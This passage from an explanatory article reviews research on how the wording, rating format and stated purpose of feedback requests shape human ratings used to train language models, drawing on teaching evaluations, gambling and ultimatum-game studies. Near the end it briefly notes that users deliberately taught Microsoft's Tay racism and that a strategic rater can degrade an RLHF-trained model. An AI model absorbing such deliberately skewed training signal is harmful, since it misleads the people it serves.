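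After the three tasks, the gap had narrowed but not closed. Ratings fell among people who had expected a stronger model and rose among those who had expected a weaker one. But the groups did not use equally good models. A description can only oversell a model if a stronger one exists, so the oversold group used weaker models on average, and some of the change in ratings reflects real differences in model quality. Morabito and colleagues focus on how much ratings changed rather than on the size of the remaining gap, so it is hard to say how long a description influences ratings.

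The description had no detectable effect on the quality of what people produced with the model, but the model's actual strength did affect it. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores correlated only weakly with those of human raters (about 0.3), although the human raters agreed with one another no better. Scores this noisy could miss a small effect of the description.

The study measured general impressions of a model rather than choices between two replies, so it provides no direct evidence about preference labels. The paper nevertheless concludes that the preference data behind public leaderboards reflect expectations at least as much as the models themselves, which goes well beyond what the researchers tested.

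The likely effect on labels depends on what raters compare. If a request praises a model and then shows two of its replies, the praise may raise raters' opinions of both by about the same amount, and an equal rise would cancel out in the Bradley–Terry formula. The effect would remain if the praise applied to only one reply, or if raters scored each reply on its own and the developer compared those scores with another model's.

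The direction of the effect could also depend on the question. On the acronym task, people who had read about a weaker model were the most likely to say that the model they used had met or exceeded their expectations, averaging 2.37 on a three-point scale, against 2.06 for people who had read about a stronger one. Part of this difference must come from the better models that group had used. Still, high expectations could plausibly raise answers to "How intelligent is this assistant?" while lowering answers to "Was this reply better than you expected?"

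In live conversations, a description of the model can also change the model's output. During the acronym task, people who expected a strong model sent more and shorter messages, mostly commands, while those who expected a weak one wrote longer messages that built on the model's ideas. If the two groups later rate their conversations, they are rating different material. A developer can avoid this by giving all raters the same finished replies.

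### Warning raters about a bias

A developer who knows that raters favour something irrelevant, such as length, might warn them about it in the instructions. The best evidence on such warnings comes from university students' ratings of their teachers, where many studies have found that women receive lower scores.

Peterson, Biederman and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating gender bias in student evaluations of teaching*, studied four large classes, two with male instructors and two with female ones. Within each class, they randomly gave students either the standard form or the same form with an added warning about bias. Students who received the warning rated the female instructors significantly higher than students who did not. The warning made no difference to the male instructors' ratings.

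Random assignment makes the comparison between forms sound, but only two women taught these classes, so the size of the effect could be quite different for other teachers. The College Fix's *Researchers improve teacher evaluations for women by telling students they're biased* quotes part of the added text, which, besides the warning, includes a statement that students' opinions influence the yearly review of instructors. Telling students how their answers will be used may have a separate effect on their ratings.

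Boring and Philippe (2021), in *Reducing Discrimination in the Field*, separated two parts of a warning. One group of students received an email urging them not to discriminate. Another received the same appeal with specific information about how students, especially men, had discriminated against female teachers in earlier years. Students at other campuses received no email. Because the emails went out after the evaluation period had begun, the researchers could compare ratings from before and after:

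effect = (after − before, with email) − (after − before, without email)

The second bracket removes any change that would have happened anyway, provided ratings at both sets of campuses would otherwise have moved in parallel. The appeal alone had no significant effect. The version with information significantly reduced the rating gap between male and female teachers, mainly because male students gave female teachers higher scores.

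Neither experiment shows why the warning raised women's scores. Students may have noticed an unfair habit and corrected it, or they may have kept the same opinions but scored women higher to avoid looking sexist, even to themselves. The unchanged scores for men rule out a general increase in leniency, but they fit both explanations.

Boring and Philippe's result is some evidence against the idea that students changed their scores because they felt pressured. Students who read an appeal not to discriminate already know what the university wants, yet the appeal had no effect on its own. The information gave students a reason to doubt their first impression. But it also singled out male students, who may have felt accused, and only they changed their scores.

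Telling the two apart requires cases with known right answers. Suppose a developer warns raters that people tend to prefer longer replies, and tests the warning on 200 pairs of replies. In half of the pairs, the longer reply is better because it contains a necessary step, and in the other half, the shorter reply is better because the longer one is padded. The figures below are invented.

| Instructions | Correct when the longer reply is better | Correct when the shorter reply is better | Correct overall |
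|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 75% |
| Warning that corrects the bias | 88 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 84% |
| Warning that adds a pressure | 65 of 100 | 85 of 100 | 75% |

Both warnings make raters choose shorter replies more often, but the second replaces a bias towards long replies with a bias towards short ones. A developer who looked only at how often raters chose the shorter reply would call both warnings a success, and might even prefer the second. Teaching evaluations rarely allow a test like this, since nobody knows what score a teacher deserves.

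A trial should also keep its data out of real decisions. In *Bias intervention messaging in student evaluations of teaching*, researchers at the University of New South Wales wanted to test such messages in 18 large science courses. They used a separate survey in the middle of term that imitated the official form, because the official scores affect instructors' careers. A developer could likewise test a warning on a separate batch of replies and keep the raters' answers out of training.

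### Rules for wording a request

These results support a few working rules, some more firmly than others.

- Name the quality that matters. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" brought answers closer to the intended standard than "Which path do you prefer?" did. If the developer cares about accuracy, "Which reply is more accurate?" is a better question than "Which reply is better?" The evidence for this rule comes from 18 people and a grid world.
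- Try each wording on raters before using it. The question about which path people would "prefer to start with" pushed answers towards a standard that its writers had not intended.
- Ask some raters the reverse question. If 75% would not allow a reply and 54% would forbid it, the developer has learned that about a fifth of raters may not feel strongly. If the figures are 35% and 34%, the choice of verb hardly matters for that item.
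- If only one version is possible, prefer "forbid" to "allow", because people understand the answers to it more consistently. Report the verb along with the percentage.
- Leave out the model's name, rank and reputation. People who read that a model was weak thought it less intelligent before they had used it, and using it did not fully close the gap. If raters have to know which model they are judging, ask what they expect of it first, so that the analysis can take their expectations into account.
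- If a warning is necessary, give evidence of the specific bias, since a general appeal to be fair had no significant effect on teaching evaluations. Include items on which the answer that the warning discourages is the correct one.
- Add one sentence at a time. The form that raised women's scores combined a warning about bias with a reminder that the scores had consequences, so its effect can't be credited to the warning alone.

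## Choosing the rating format

After wording the question, a developer has to choose a format for the answer. In the earlier example of the withheld deposit, reply A is short and correct, while reply B is long and sympathetic but gives a false legal deadline. Each format records only part of what a rater thinks of the two replies.

| Format | Example answer | What the developer can't recover |
|---|---|---|
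| Pairwise choice | A | How much better A is, and whether either reply is good |
| Score for each reply | A: 6, B: 4 | What this rater means by a 6 |
| Ranking of several replies | A, C, B, D | How far apart neighbouring replies are |
| Strength of preference | A is much better | Whether either reply is good, and what this rater means by "much" |
| Tie | About the same | Any slight preference |
| Don't know | I can't judge this | Which way the rater was leaning |
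| Written comment | B's deadline is wrong | What the rater noticed but didn't mention |

The first row matters most for training, because reward models usually learn from pairwise choices. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that such choices reveal only the differences between scores. Comparing two excellent replies can therefore produce the same record as comparing two dreadful ones. A developer who wants to know whether a reply is good enough to send to a tenant needs a different format.

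### Leniency and selective politeness

Scores do say how good a rater thinks a reply is, but they also pick up the rater's habits. Leniency is a general upward shift in a rater's scores that doesn't reflect quality, and it can come from temperament or from what the rater thinks the scores are for. If a rater adds the same amount L to the true quality of both replies, qA and qB, the difference is unchanged:

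(qA + L) − (qB + L) = qA − qB

Comparing two replies by their separate scores works only if the same rater scores both. If a lenient rater scores one and a strict rater scores the other, the gap between the scores reflects the difference between the raters as well as any difference between the replies.

It also works only if the scale leaves room for higher ratings. Suppose A deserves 6.5 and B deserves 5.5 on a slider that stops at 7.

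| Added to A | Added to B | Recorded A | Recorded B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 7 | −0.5 |

In the second row, A would have scored 7.5, but the slider stops at 7, which halves the gap between the replies. If the rater were slightly more lenient, the gap would disappear. Subtracting the rater's average score can't restore the lost difference, because the slider never recorded it. Asking the rater to choose between the replies avoids the problem, since a lenient rater can still see that A is better.

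In the last row, the rater adds 1.5 only to the weaker reply, B, perhaps because B is so sympathetic that marking it down feels unkind. This reverses the order, as happens whenever the extra credit for the weaker reply is larger than the true gap. A pairwise choice removes leniency applied equally to both replies, but it wouldn't help here, because a rater who is reluctant to mark B down can simply pick B.

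### Choosing a bet and pricing it

The algebra assumes that raters give each quality the same weight whichever way they answer. The casino experiment that Slovic reviewed is evidence against this, and it grew out of three earlier experiments. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked people to choose one bet from each pair, then to price each bet on its own. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both were worth about $3.95 on average.

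| Experiment | People analysed | Price requested | Chose the safer bet, then priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, then priced the safer bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173 | Lowest selling price, imaginary bets | 83% | 6% |
| 2 | 66 | Highest buying price, imaginary bets | 51% | 27% |
| 3 | 14 | Lowest selling price, real money | 56% | 11% |

Each percentage is a share of the times people chose that kind of bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic showed that careless answers alone could not produce such a lopsided pattern. Indifference doesn't explain it either. In the first experiment, people rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4. When they chose the safer bet, the average rating was 3.1, whether or not their later prices contradicted the choice.

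The second experiment gives the best clue to the cause. The size of the possible loss affected only people's choices, while the size of the prize affected only their prices. People seem to set a price by starting from the prize and adjusting downwards, usually by too little, but they have no such starting point when choosing between two bets. One participant explained that the long shot's value had changed because "it wasn't being compared with something".

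In earlier work, however, the same researchers found that ratings of how attractive a bet was depended mainly on the odds, just as choices did. The reversals between choices and prices therefore don't show that choices will conflict with scores from 1 to 7 for AI replies. A closer parallel would be asking raters what a reply is worth in dollars, or how many minutes it would save, since those units could draw attention to some features of a reply over others.

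After the third experiment, the researchers pressed 11 people about their contradictions. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after seeing how someone could use the contradiction to keep taking their points. Two refused, saying that both answers reflected their feelings. Some of the original answers had evidently not been thought through, but the interviewers became increasingly directive, so some people may have changed their answers just to comply. A developer could show raters their conflicting answers and ask which they stand by, without arguing for either.

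### Scores and choices for the same AI replies

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested this more directly in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*. They had 33 people on a graduate computer science course judge 720 items from an Anthropic dataset, each with a conversation and two possible replies. In one format, people scored each reply from 1 to 5 for quality. In the other, they saw both replies and picked one or neither, then said whether the better reply was a little or much better. Each person judged the same items in both formats at different times.

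In this experiment, pairwise choices weren't clearly more consistent than scores, although developers often prefer them because they expect them to be easier for people and more consistent. Two people's choices matched on 59% of items, and the preferences implied by their scores matched on 54%. Weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and treats a tie as a smaller disagreement than an opposite choice, was 0.40 for choices and 0.38 for scores.

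People also disagreed with themselves across formats. Their scores and choices implied the same answer in 60% of cases. In another 28%, one format gave a tie and the other a winner, and in 12% the two formats gave opposite winners. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the formats may measure different things, but nobody repeated the same format, so some or all of the disagreement could be ordinary inconsistency. Raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* agreed with their own earlier comparisons only 68% of the time, even though the format hadn't changed.

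The study also found that the items people disagreed about most in one format were mostly different from those they disagreed about most in the other. The paper concludes that what is hard to judge depends more on the format than on the item. This is weak evidence because only two people rated each item, so a single unusual answer can make an easy item look divisive.

In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), separate groups scored or ranked replies and explained their answers. The explanations for rankings tended to be longer and analysed the differences between replies in more detail. For one pair where scores and rankings favoured different replies, the people ranking them preferred the denser reply and found the other dull. Comparing replies seems to direct attention to what distinguishes them. That helps when only B contains the false deadline, but if both replies contained it, raters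 might not mention it.

### The number of points on a scale

A developer who uses scores has to decide how many points to offer. *Scaling Down Inequality* (Rivera and Tilcsik, 2019) studied a North American university that replaced its 10-point scale for teaching evaluations with a 6-point one. Women in the most male-dominated fields received lower ratings than men on the 10-point scale, but the gap disappeared on the 6-point scale.

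Other things may have changed at the university at the same time, so the researchers also ran an experiment. Everyone read the same lecture transcript, but the instructor's gender and the number of points on the rating scale varied at random. The result was similar, and this time a difference in teaching quality couldn't explain it. The researchers' explanation is that a perfect 10 suggests brilliance in a way that a 6 out of 6 doesn't, and people associate brilliance more readily with men.

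Something similar could happen with AI replies. A rater might give reply A 6 out of 6 because it does everything the tenant needed, but only 8 out of 10 on a longer scale because four sentences about carpet wear don't seem brilliant. A more impressive reply might get the 10. But a coarse scale can also hide real differences, so the university's result doesn't justify short scales in general. An experiment with one identical lecture can't show how many of those differences a coarse scale would preserve.

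*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that people's and language models' scores for AI outputs agreed most on a scale from 0 to 5. This is useful to a developer who wants a model to imitate human scores, but it doesn't show that people judge more accurately on that scale. On a scale of any length, describing each point (for example, "correct and complete, but hard to follow") leaves raters less to guess than a number alone.

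### Ties and missing views

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) analysed ties on Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares replies from different models. The median tie rate was 11.4% across pairs of models with at least 200 clear votes, but it rose to 21.1% among closely matched pairs, where the developer most needs to know how small the difference is.

Dropping ties makes the difference between two replies look larger. Suppose that, of 100 raters, 40 prefer reply A, 30 prefer reply B and 30 call it a tie. If the developer discards the ties, A wins 57% of the remaining votes and its Bradley–Terry lead is ln(40/30), or 0.29. If each tie counts as half a vote for each reply, A gets 55% and its lead is ln(55/45), or 0.20. The Chatbot Arena analysis found the same tendency and describes estimates without ties as a best case.

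A developer can also build ties into the model of how people choose. The usual way is to add a number k, greater than 1, to the formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + k × exp(−(rA − rB)))

The probability that B wins has the same form with the scores swapped, and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie. With k = 5 and equal scores, each reply has a 1/6 chance of winning and the chance of a tie is 2/3. *Reward Lightning* (2026) used k = 5 to train a reward model for generated video. The paper explains that the ordinary formula often gives tied pairs sizeable score gaps, while the version with ties keeps those gaps near zero.

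The choice of format doesn't always matter. *RENEW* (2026) compared training with and without ties on three simulated tasks and found small, inconsistent effects. But its judge was a program that declared a tie only when two outputs had exactly the same error. Human raters also declare ties when they haven't looked at a pair closely, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of human ties.

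Using the same rating for ties and uncertainty causes a problem in training. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale whose middle point covers both raters who find two replies about equal and raters who are unsure which is better. A judgment that the replies are equal is a reason to move their scores closer together, but an unsure rater has given no reason to move them. Some raters will also choose a tie to save effort. Including a few pairs with an obvious winner throughout the task would show how often this happens.

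### How much better

A choice between two replies also doesn't show how much better the preferred one is. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example in which one model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt and another improves the wording on two others. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, but the first is far better if a rater values the medical correction at 100 and each change of wording at 0.2. Collecting more choices wouldn't reveal this difference, because nearly everyone may prefer the improved reply on all three prompts.

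The paper proves that no training method that uses only people's choices between pairs of replies can always find the model each person prefers. Two people can make the same choice for every pair but disagree about which model is better overall, because they give different weight to different prompts.

Whitfill and Slocum asked labellers how much they would pay to replace the worse reply with the better one. They collected more than 25,000 of these judgments from five labellers, who reported that naming an amount took about 6–10% longer than just choosing the better reply. They also ran 401 small tests, each comparing two models that differed on only three prompts, few enough that labellers could say which model they preferred overall. A method that used the amounts favoured the preferred model in 90% of the tests, compared with 83% for a method that used only choices.

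The gains were less clear when the researchers trained a chatbot on the real data. The two methods scored about the same on held-out pairs, at 51.6% and 51.1%. Using the amounts improved results on pairs with a large stated value but worsened them on pairs that differed in style. On a benchmark that compares replies with GPT-4's, the win rate rose from 3.8% to 5.9%.

Nobody actually paid anything. Some judgments were also easy, as in one of the paper's high-value pairs, where the losing reply was just "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message. Asking for an amount of money also risks the reversals that Lichtenstein and Slovic found. Labellers priced the difference between two replies rather than each reply alone, so they were still comparing replies, but the study didn't test whether this prevents reversals.

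Verbal labels such as "slightly better" and "much better" are a simpler option. Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models on two public datasets with seven levels of preference. Their method learns cut-off points that match each label to a range of gaps between the two replies' scores. For example, "slightly better" might cover gaps between 0.3 and 1. In one comparison, a model trained this way made 282 errors on a benchmark, while a model trained only on which reply raters preferred made 433.

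The average size of the errors also fell, from 3.83 to 0.50, which the paper presents as the more dramatic improvement. This figure calls for more caution than the number of errors because the two methods score on different scales, and a method that gives smaller scores overall will also appear to make smaller errors. The new method did better than other methods that used strength of preference in most comparisons, but not all.

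Labels for strength of preference don't have to be exact. Shifting every label by one level barely changed the benchmark results, since the cut-off points could move to compensate. But the method learns one set of cut-off points for all raters, so it doesn't account for some raters saying "much better" more readily than others.

Some researchers try to infer the strength of a preference without asking raters about it. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann (2025) uses response times and agreement between raters as clues, but warns that both are noisy and can reflect other things. A slow answer could mean that the replies were nearly equal, or that one of them was long.

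### Ranking several replies

Ranking can reveal groups of raters that pairwise choices hide. Suppose that in one population, half of the raters rank three replies A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, while in another population all six orders are equally common. If each rater judges only one pair, every pair splits 50–50 in both populations. Full rankings would show that the first population consists of two opposed groups who agree that B belongs in the middle. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of training methods, cites a proof that pairwise choices alone can't identify hidden types of rater, and that rankings of at least three replies are necessary.

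A ranking can hide inconsistency in a rater's preferences. A rater might prefer response A to B because it is accurate, B to C because it is kind, and C to A because it is short. Comparing the responses in pairs would record this cycle, but a ranking must contradict at least one of these preferences.

Ranking many long replies is tiring. One shortcut is to ask raters for only the best and the worst. If a rater picks A as the best of four replies and D as the worst, the developer learns that A beats the other three and that B and C beat D. That gives five of the six possible comparisons, as *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025) notes. Only the order of B and C remains unknown.

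### Written comments

Comments can reveal problems that no fixed option covers. If a rater picks B and writes "it cites the law", the developer knows that the rater missed the false deadline. Comments can also show that raters understood "helpful" differently. But raters are explaining a judgment they have already made, and people don't always know what influenced them.

Requiring a comment for only some ratings can change the ratings people give. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) describes an experiment in which people checked labels they believed an AI had produced. They were less likely to correct a label when reporting an error also meant supplying the right value. A form that demands an explanation only for scores below 4 could similarly discourage low scores. If a short comment is required for every item, or for a random sample of items chosen in advance, raters can't avoid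 writing one by giving a higher score.

### Questions on one screen or several

Requests often ask about several qualities of the same output, such as helpfulness and safety. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) compared layouts for such questions by having 917 people label 3,000 tweets, and its results show how much the arrangement can matter.

| Layout | Offensive | Hate speech |
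|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The single screen let people tick either label, both, or neither. Ticking one box may have felt like enough, which would be a case of satisficing. In the last two layouts, people applied each label less often when it came in the second half of the task. Kern and colleagues suggest tiredness as a possible reason. Beck also reports that people became slightly less likely to call a tweet hateful or offensive as they worked through the task. They may have been tired, or earlier tweets may have made later ones seem milder.

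The direction of these effects differs between studies. In an earlier study that the paper cites, people labelled 40.0% of tweets offensive when both questions shared a screen and about 34–35% when the questions were on separate screens. The later experiment found the opposite. Question order also had a larger effect on hate speech labels in the earlier study, where people labelled 46.6% of tweets hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. A developer therefore can't correct for a layout with a fixed adjustment. It is safer to keep the layout the same across batches and randomise the order of both questions and items.

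### Reading a reply or hearing it

Raters can also read or hear the same words. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) used a synthetic voice to make spoken versions of the replies in 100 conversations, each with two replies. They randomly assigned people to read or hear the replies, and analysed answers from 94 people. Raters received the two replies one after the other, scored each on a slider from 1 to 100 that hid the number, and then chose the better reply or a tie.

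The readers' and listeners' average scores favoured the same reply on only 53 of the 100 prompts, about what chance would give. Not all of the disagreement can be attributed to the voice, because many of the pairs were close. In the group of prompts where AI judges saw the smallest differences, a single person's ratings matched the full panel's choice only about half the time. Readers and listeners agreed more often when the difference between the replies was larger. The study still provides good evidence that the effect of speech varied from prompt to prompt and did not consistently favour one kind of answer.

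Listeners also declared a winner on a smaller difference in scores than readers did, with a median gap of 20 points compared with 34. If a developer counted only gaps of 30 points or more as preferences, a typical audio win would become a tie, while a typical text win would still count. A more expressive voice seemed to bring listeners closer to readers, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

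Both readers and listeners scored the second reply higher, by an estimated 2.6 points. Longer replies also scored higher, though the effect was weaker in audio, where raters can't see a reply's length at a glance. In their comments, readers mentioned "detail" more often, while listeners more often mentioned the "user" and "help". Developers building a voice assistant should therefore have raters listen to replies, and should randomise which reply plays first.

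### Matching the format to the target

The best format depends on what the developer plans to do with the answer.

| What the developer wants to know | Suitable format |
|---|---|
| Which of two replies people prefer | Pairwise choice, with separate buttons for a tie and "I can't judge this" |
| Whether a reply breaks a written rule | A yes-or-no question about each reply, with one rule per question |
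| How good a reply is on its own | A score on a scale with a description for each point |
| Which improvements matter most | Strength of preference |
| Whether raters fall into groups with different tastes | Rankings of three or more replies by the same person |
| Why a reply succeeds or fails | A comment with every answer, or with a random sample |

Many requests need more than one rating format. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), raters first scored each reply separately against fixed limits, such as those on safety and factual support, then compared replies for overall preference. Separate scoring suits rules that a reply must never break, because a reply with a false legal deadline could still win a comparison against a worse reply.

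Scoring first could also influence the comparison, since raters may pick the reply they scored higher to stay consistent. To check for this, a developer can have a random half of the raters compare the replies before scoring them. If the two groups prefer different replies, the comparisons made first are the better measure of overall preference, because those raters chose before the list of rules could influence what they looked for.

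## Telling raters what their answers will be used for

A feedback request usually also gives raters some idea of how their answers will be used. Universities tested the effect of telling students this decades before anyone trained a chatbot, because students' ratings may help an instructor improve or help a committee decide whether to promote the instructor. Three experiments compared students who expected administrators to use the ratings with students who didn't, and each had a different result.

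Aleamoni and Hexner (1980), in *A review of the research on student evaluation*, told some students that the results would be used for administrative decisions and others that only the instructor would use them. The students who expected administrative use rated the course and instructor more favourably on every aspect.

Centra (1975), in *The Influence of Different Directions on Student Ratings of Instruction*, predicted the same leniency but did not find it. Every other student in a class read that the results would affect tenure, salary or promotion, while the rest read that only the instructor would use them, to improve teaching. Across 16 classes in one term and 25 in the next, the differences between the two groups' ratings were neither especially large nor consistent.

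*The influence of differing administrative instructions on student ratings of instructors* (1981) found that students were harsher, not more lenient, when they expected their ratings to be used administratively. The researchers randomly assigned sections taught by ten graduate teaching assistants to one of three statements: that the ratings had an administrative purpose, merely fulfilled a regulation, or would help the instructor improve. The differences explained less than 3% of the variance in ratings.

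### Why the three experiments disagree

Centra's design gives the cleanest comparison because students given different directions sat in the same class and judged the same instructor, so any difference in teaching quality affected both groups equally. The design's likely weakness is that students could compare forms with their neighbours, or already knew what the university did with ratings.

In the teaching assistant experiment, everyone in a section got the same statement. With only ten instructors spread across three statements, one unpopular section could lower a group's average. The harsher ratings may therefore be partly due to chance.

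An effect that explains "less than 3%" of the variance is also larger than it sounds. If two equally large groups differ by d standard deviations, that difference explains d²/(d² + 4) of the variance, so 3% corresponds to a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations. An effect of that size could matter to an instructor near the cut-off for promotion.

Knowing that their ratings counted may also have made students more generous to instructors they liked and harsher to those they disliked. The average could then move in either direction, depending on the instructor. To detect this, researchers would have to check whether the ratings also became more spread out.

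*Where all the Children are Above Average* (Jawahar and Williams, 1998) combined 22 experiments on the purpose of performance ratings, most of them about employees. Ratings for administrative purposes averaged 0.25 standard deviations higher than ratings for research or staff development, though the effect depended heavily on who was rating whom. Correcting for noise in the ratings, by dividing by the square root of an assumed reliability of 0.60, raises the average estimate to 0.32.

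| Setting | Average corrected effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Real workplaces and classrooms | 0.41 |
| Laboratory studies | 0.09 |
| Raters from organisations | 0.50 |
| Student raters | 0.22 |
| Superiors rating subordinates | 0.40 |
| Subordinates rating superiors | 0.09 |

Some of these averages rest on only six or eight studies. But they suggest that the effect is small when students rate instructors, so experiments could easily find slightly positive, negligible or negative effects. Jawahar and Williams estimated that true effects across all settings could range from −0.46 to 1.11.

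The workplace figures are probably a poor guide to how paid annotators rate AI outputs. Managers have reasons to be lenient, such as avoiding a confrontation or protecting someone's pay rise. Annotators don't risk a confrontation with a model when they give it a low score. Leniency is more plausible when raters judge example replies that colleagues wrote, or when they believe low scores will end the project that pays them.

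Telling annotators that their answers will train an AI could still change those answers for another reason. Raters may care what the AI learns.

### Rejecting money to train an AI

Three psychologists and computer scientists at Washington University in St. Louis tested this with the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money. The other, the responder, can accept the split or reject it, which leaves both with nothing. People tend to reject offers below about 30% of the total, although a responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero.

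In the first experiment in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), each participant played 24 rounds as the responder, half with an AI proposer and half with a human one. In each round, the proposer offered the responder between $1 and $6 out of $10, and the researchers counted offers of $3 or less as unfair.

Participants were randomly assigned to a training group (110 people) or a control group (103 people). The training group read that their responses would train an AI, which they would encounter in a later session. In every round they also saw a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI". The control group was told nothing about training.

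The training group rejected more of the unfair offers than the other group did, but both treated fair offers about the same. Whether the proposer was a person or an AI made no significant difference.

The training group expected to meet the AI later, so they might have been trying to get better offers for themselves. A second experiment therefore divided 335 people into three groups. One group trained an AI that they would meet, another trained an AI that only other people would meet, and a control group heard nothing about training. Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the control group, with no detectable difference between them. They also accepted slightly fewer fair offers, apparently because they turned down more offers of $4.

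Based on the reported test statistics, the gap in acceptance of unfair offers was roughly 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.6 to 0.7 in the second. Both gaps are larger than the average effect of rating purpose on student raters.

Players sacrificed very little, however. They received only 5% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost 15 cents if that round was chosen, or about 0.6 cents on average. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people accept more unfair offers when more money is at stake. This limits what the experiment shows about generosity, but it matters less for AI feedback, because an annotator who picks a different reply to influence what the model learns usually gives up nothing.

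The webcam picture is a more serious problem. It may have made people feel watched, which could change behaviour on its own, and it reminded them of the training 24 times. One sentence at the top of a page of instructions might have a much smaller effect.

People also have motives other than fairness when they train an AI. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, and shut it down within 16 hours because users had deliberately taught it to be racist and antisemitic. Telling people that they are training an AI gives them a chance to shape its behavior, which different people will use for different purposes.

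### Habit, intuition or conviction

The team's next paper, *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), reported five experiments, all with the same basic result. The researchers also invited participants to play again and told them their responses would no longer train an AI. People who had trained an AI the first time kept up their changed behaviour, which the researchers attribute to habit.

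Habit is a reasonable explanation, but others fit too. Some people may have wanted to stay consistent with their earlier choices. Others may have doubted the new statement because they already knew the researchers were interested in AI training. Or the first session may have led people to form a view of unfair offers, which they then acted on.

If a developer tells raters in March that their answers will train a model, and in April that the answers are only for evaluation, the March statement may still affect the April answers. To compare two statements, the developer should show each one to a different group of raters.

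The experiments don't establish what people were trying to do. According to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (Washington University in St. Louis), the researchers didn't ask participants for their motives. Kool, one of the three researchers, suggested that people might not have been thinking about future consequences and "could just be taking the easy way out" by following an impulse to reject unfair offers.

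In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) tried to distinguish impulse from calculation by changing what the AI would learn. Participants still responded to offers, but some were told that they were training an AI responder. In a later session, the AI would respond either to their own proposals or to other people's.

A calculating, selfish player who is offered $2 out of $10 would accept. Accepting earns the player $2 now and teaches the AI to accept low offers, so when the player later becomes the proposer, they can offer the AI $2 and keep $8.

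In three experiments, people rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues concluded that people rely more on intuition than deliberation when they train an AI.

The result is good evidence against selfish calculation, but it doesn't show that people failed to deliberate. Someone who decided after careful thought that an AI shouldn't put up with unfair treatment would also reject the $2. A better test would compare people who must answer within a few seconds with people who must wait before answering. If the extra rejections disappeared with more time, they would look like impulses rather than considered judgments.

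### A different result from dictator games

These experiments all come from one research team. The closest independent test is *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022). It used dictator games, in which one person decides how to divide a sum of money and the other has no say.

The 161 dictators each made 30 choices between two ways of splitting points, which the researchers converted into euros. An algorithm then learned from a dictator's choices, predicted what that person would choose in a 31st round, and made that choice for real. Everyone knew this from the start. The groups differed in who else the algorithm would affect:

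- In the baseline group, the algorithm decided only for the dictator and their partner.
- In a second group, the dictator's choices also helped train the algorithm that would decide for a future pair of strangers.
- In a third group, the dictator also earned half of whatever the future dictator received from the algorithm.
- A fourth group had the same arrangement, but with a 50% chance that the dictator would get half of the future receiver's payoff instead.

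Learning that strangers would be affected did not by itself make dictators more generous, and neither did a share in the future dictator's earnings. Only the fourth group, who might end up in the weaker position, chose equal splits significantly more often. Self-interest alone doesn't explain this, because about 90% of a dictator's expected earnings still came from points that went to the dictator's side.

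In the dictator games, the baseline group was also training an algorithm, but only for themselves and a partner, while the other group was training it for strangers as well. The comparison can't show what happens when people first learn that they are training an algorithm, so the result doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that people rejected unfair offers in order to train an AI for others.

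The games also differ in that a responder who gets a bad offer has someone to punish, whereas a dictator has to give up money without provocation. The stakes were higher too, with average earnings of about €13. Most groups had 30 to 34 dictators, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

The two lines of research suggest that telling people about training can change what they do, but that concern for future strangers doesn't reliably cause the change. Including "Your answers will help millions of users" in a request may therefore have less effect than its author hopes.

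The number of other raters could matter too. *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022) describes a companion experiment that varied how much each person's choices contributed to an algorithm's training data. People in the ultimatum game studies could easily imagine an AI learning directly from them, but an annotator who is one of thousands may feel less responsible for how the model behaves.

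### What this means for language-model feedback

No experiment appears to have varied what raters are told about how their judgments of language-model replies will be used. The existing evidence is about splitting money, and in practice raters are often told little about use. In *HumT DumT* (2025), for example, raters read a user's message and two chatbot replies, then picked the reply they preferred. The form stated that the knowledge gained "may have academic or industrial value". Some raters might take this to mean a journal article and others a commercial product.

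In theory, raters who know that their answers will change a model may misreport their preferences to pull it towards what they personally want. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that existing RLHF methods give raters an incentive to do this, and that a single strategic rater can make a trained model almost arbitrarily worse.

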